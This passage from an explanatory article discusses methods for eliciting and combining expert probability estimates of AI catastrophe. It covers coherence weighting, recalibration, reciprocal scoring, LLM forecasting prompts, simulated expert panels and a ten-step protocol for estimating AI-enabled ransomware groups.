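Replacing E's answers with the consistent ones reduces the sum of the three squared errors by ι², here 0.0012, whether the catastrophe happens before 2050, later or never. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that such adjustments always improved accuracy in its experiment. But the gain can be tiny, and the adjusted answers may still be far too high or low.

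Giving more weight to people whose judgments are coherent is riskier. Collins and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which people judged related statements, such as that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that he was Buzz Aldrin, and that he was one of the two. Coherence weighting generally helped, but the harshest weightings sometimes reduced accuracy. Coherence on one task was also of limited use for predicting accuracy on another. The weights work less well if the survey makes consistency easy.

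For rare catastrophes, the distance formula also favours people who give low numbers. A's separate risks add up to twice A's total, while E's add up to only 15% more than E's total. Yet A keeps most of the weight because A's numbers are all small. The fall from 5.7% to 3.0% is therefore partly a product of the formula. Measuring relative inconsistency might be fairer, but analysts would first need to test it on rare events with known frequencies.

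### Which methods can remove a shared bias?

Suppose all five people saw the same alarming figure, and it doubled the odds each would otherwise have given of the event happening by 2100. The median and the geometric mean of their odds would both double, and so would any weighted version. Extremising by 1.5 would increase the error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Checking their answers for coherence wouldn't expose the error either, since a person can scale up all their answers consistently.

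Weighting by test score can reduce a bias that some people have and others don't. If everyone has it, the analyst has to correct the estimates using outcomes. This is called recalibration, and one version is

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

The analyst chooses a and b to fit questions that have already resolved. Extremising is the case where a = 0 and b is above 1. If events that the group gives a 20% chance happen only 11% of the time, halving the odds would correct the error. The same correction would turn the example's 5.7% into 2.9%.

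The correction works only if the group makes the same error on the target question as on the resolved questions. This is plausible for two questions about next year's benchmarks, though forecasters have recently guessed both too high and too low on those. Nobody can check this assumption for an AI catastrophe. Removing the cause of the bias is therefore more promising. Hiding the alarming figure would work even if everyone were equally susceptible to it, and an outside measurement, such as a trial that times people with and without AI, could replace the group's judgment.

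### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that resolves in 2100. Reciprocal scoring rewards them sooner. The organiser randomly splits skilled forecasters into two teams, asks each team to predict the other's median forecast, and can score these predictions the next day.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why rewarding teams for predicting each other's forecasts might produce honest forecasts. If each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to choose. Since the teams can't communicate, the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to study the question carefully.

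Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. Forecasters rewarded under it were as accurate as those rewarded according to the outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that participants under the two reward schemes also spent equally long on the questions and consulted equally many sources.

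The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to reciprocal scoring, scoring against outcomes or a control group. As the paper acknowledges, people in the reciprocal-scoring group predicted the answers of separately recruited superforecasters, not those of another team with the same incentives. The results therefore show that people try hard to match a group known to be accurate, but they are weaker evidence about two teams trying to match each other.

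The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. Suppose an expert has seen an unpublished safety test and puts a risk at 20%, but expects the other team's median to be 5%. With a penalty of

(r − m)²,

where r is the expert's report and m is the other team's median, the best report is the value the expert expects for m. The expert should say 5% and keep quiet about the test. Similarly, if both teams have anchored on Ord's figure, they can match each other perfectly and score well for a shared mistake.

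Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that the rules must prevent collusion and low-effort guessing, such as everyone settling on an obvious number. They also suggest asking for both a personal forecast and a prediction of the other team's forecast. An expert could then report 20% as a personal forecast and 5% as the prediction. This keeps the unusual opinion on record, but only the 5% earns a reward before the outcome is known.

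They also expect large benefits from applying the method to explanations and policies. In one example, four improvements together increase the reduction in extinction risk from 2 to 4.3 percentage points, though they call the sizes of these effects guesswork.

Proposed methods for improving estimates of tiny probabilities include logarithmic scores and practice in simulated worlds. Another proposal is to break a catastrophe into conditional steps, so that forecasters don't have to estimate a tiny number directly. But this replaces one difficult judgment with several whose errors can multiply, as the ransomware model shows.

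The 2022 proposal keeps forecasters' scores neutral and leaves precaution to policymakers, though some people argue that forecasters should be penalized more for underestimating an extinction risk than for overestimating it. Neutral scoring seems right if policymakers see the estimate, because they couldn't tell how much caution a deliberately inflated one already contained.

### Can language models replace the experts?

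Language models are cheap to run and aren't affected by fatigue after 50 questions, but they are trained on human writing and can reproduce human habits. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's probability estimates were close to the experts', but its quantity estimates were much lower.

Telling a model to avoid its biases might remove them. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tried 37 additions to a plain request for a forecast. It tested each version on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 questions on topics from elections to the weather. The table shows some of the effects on the Brier score.

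| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Ask how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical base rate | −0.011 |
| Warn about anchoring | +0.001 |
| Warn about round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Lower scores are better, so the warning about round numbers may have done slight harm. Of these five changes, only the harm from Bayesian reasoning was statistically significant in the main analysis. The two base-rate prompts produced significant improvements in a simpler analysis that ignored the repeated use of the same questions and models.

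The researchers didn't plant misleading numbers, so this tested general accuracy rather than resistance to anchors. The warning about anchoring seems mostly to have moved the models' forecasts closer to 50%, from an average distance of 13.4 percentage points with the plain prompt to 11.9.

Schoenegger and colleagues then tested longer prompts and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably helped, and one written by superforecasters made forecasts worse. The models all date from 2024, so the study is poor evidence about how accurate today's models are, but it gives no reason to assume that a warning in the prompt removes a bias.

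Another approach is to simulate a panel of experts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) wanted probabilities for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies forecast in up to five rounds and saw the group's answers between rounds.

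Fifty copies of one model share the same training, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated. If each has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average has an error of

σ√([1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n).

If the errors of 50 copies of an AI model have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates reduces the error by only 10%. Averaging the estimates of nine people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it by 39%. Giving the copies different job titles in their prompts may lower the correlation, but their estimates would still not be 50 independent opinions.

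Barrett and colleagues also gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds, but a copy may be consistent only because it is anchored on its first answer. On 100 questions from Metaculus, the panel's forecasts were less extreme than the human ones. There was weak evidence that the panel was wrong more often when the copies disagreed. If so, disagreement could help analysts decide which questions to send to people.

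Such a panel would need to be very precise to support a safety case. In one small fragment of a safety case, with seven independent claims, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every claim. Rounding the confidence in each claim to 99% would lower confidence in the conclusion to 93%, and rounding it to 95% would lower confidence in the conclusion to 70%.

### A protocol for one risk parameter

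Suppose a risk analyst wants to estimate how many ten-person ransomware groups would attack small companies in a year if they had an AI that could solve a particular hacking task. The cyber experts disagreed most about quantities of this kind. The table gives one possible procedure. "Tested" means that researchers have shown what the step does on AI questions, and "borrowed" means that the support comes from another field.

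| Step | Procedure | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Halve and double the parameter in the risk model. If the total hardly changes, settle for a rough estimate. | Borrowed from medicine |
| 2 | Define the groups, the year and the AI's ability. Ask a few outsiders to explain the question back. | Borrowed from survey research |
| 3 | Give the experts an hour of training in probability. | Borrowed from geopolitical forecasting |
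| 4 | Hide the baseline and all earlier estimates. Ask each expert privately how many groups there would be without the AI. | Untested |
| 5 | Ask a random half for the number of groups with the AI, and the other half for a multiple of their first answer. | Tested as a way to detect framing effects |
| 6 | For the figure with AI, get the lowest and highest plausible values, confidence in that range, and then a best guess. | Borrowed from general-knowledge questions, with weak evidence for the order |
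| 7 | Ask experts to suppose that their guess is wrong, explain why, and guess again. Average the two guesses. | Borrowed from general-knowledge questions |
| 8 | Show the baseline and the group's anonymous answers, hold a discussion, and collect new private estimates and ranges. | Borrowed; Murray and colleagues used it without a comparison group |
| 9 | Combine the final multiples with a geometric mean, and keep the first round for comparison. | Borrowed from forecasting |
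| 10 | Widen the final range to allow for overconfidence. | Untested |

Starting with rough estimates saves effort when a model has many inputs. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes collecting rough estimates from two cancer specialists at 150–200 an hour, with a plan to refine only those that strongly affected the results.

Suppose six experts complete the procedure, and the analyst expresses their answers as multiples of the number of groups without AI:

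| Round | Six best guesses | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing the baseline | 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2, 5 | 1.8 |
| After the discussion | 1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.6 |

With a baseline of 10 groups, the central estimate is about 16. The analyst converts each expert's final range to 80% confidence, then takes the median lower bound and the median upper bound. If these are 1.1 and 2.5 times the baseline, the combined range is 11 to 25 groups.

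In Mandel and colleagues' experiments, such ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, these ranges have to be 37% wider to contain the truth 80% of the time. Widening both sides of this one by 37% on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 10 to 30 groups, which now includes the possibility that AI attracts no new groups. AI-risk experts may be more or less overconfident than those participants, so the analyst should also publish the original range.

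The published entry could then read: "The estimate is about 16 groups, compared with 10 without AI. The adjusted range is 10–30, and the experts' own range is 11–25. Before the experts saw the baseline, their answers implied 18." The six individual answers and both versions of the question should appear beside it.
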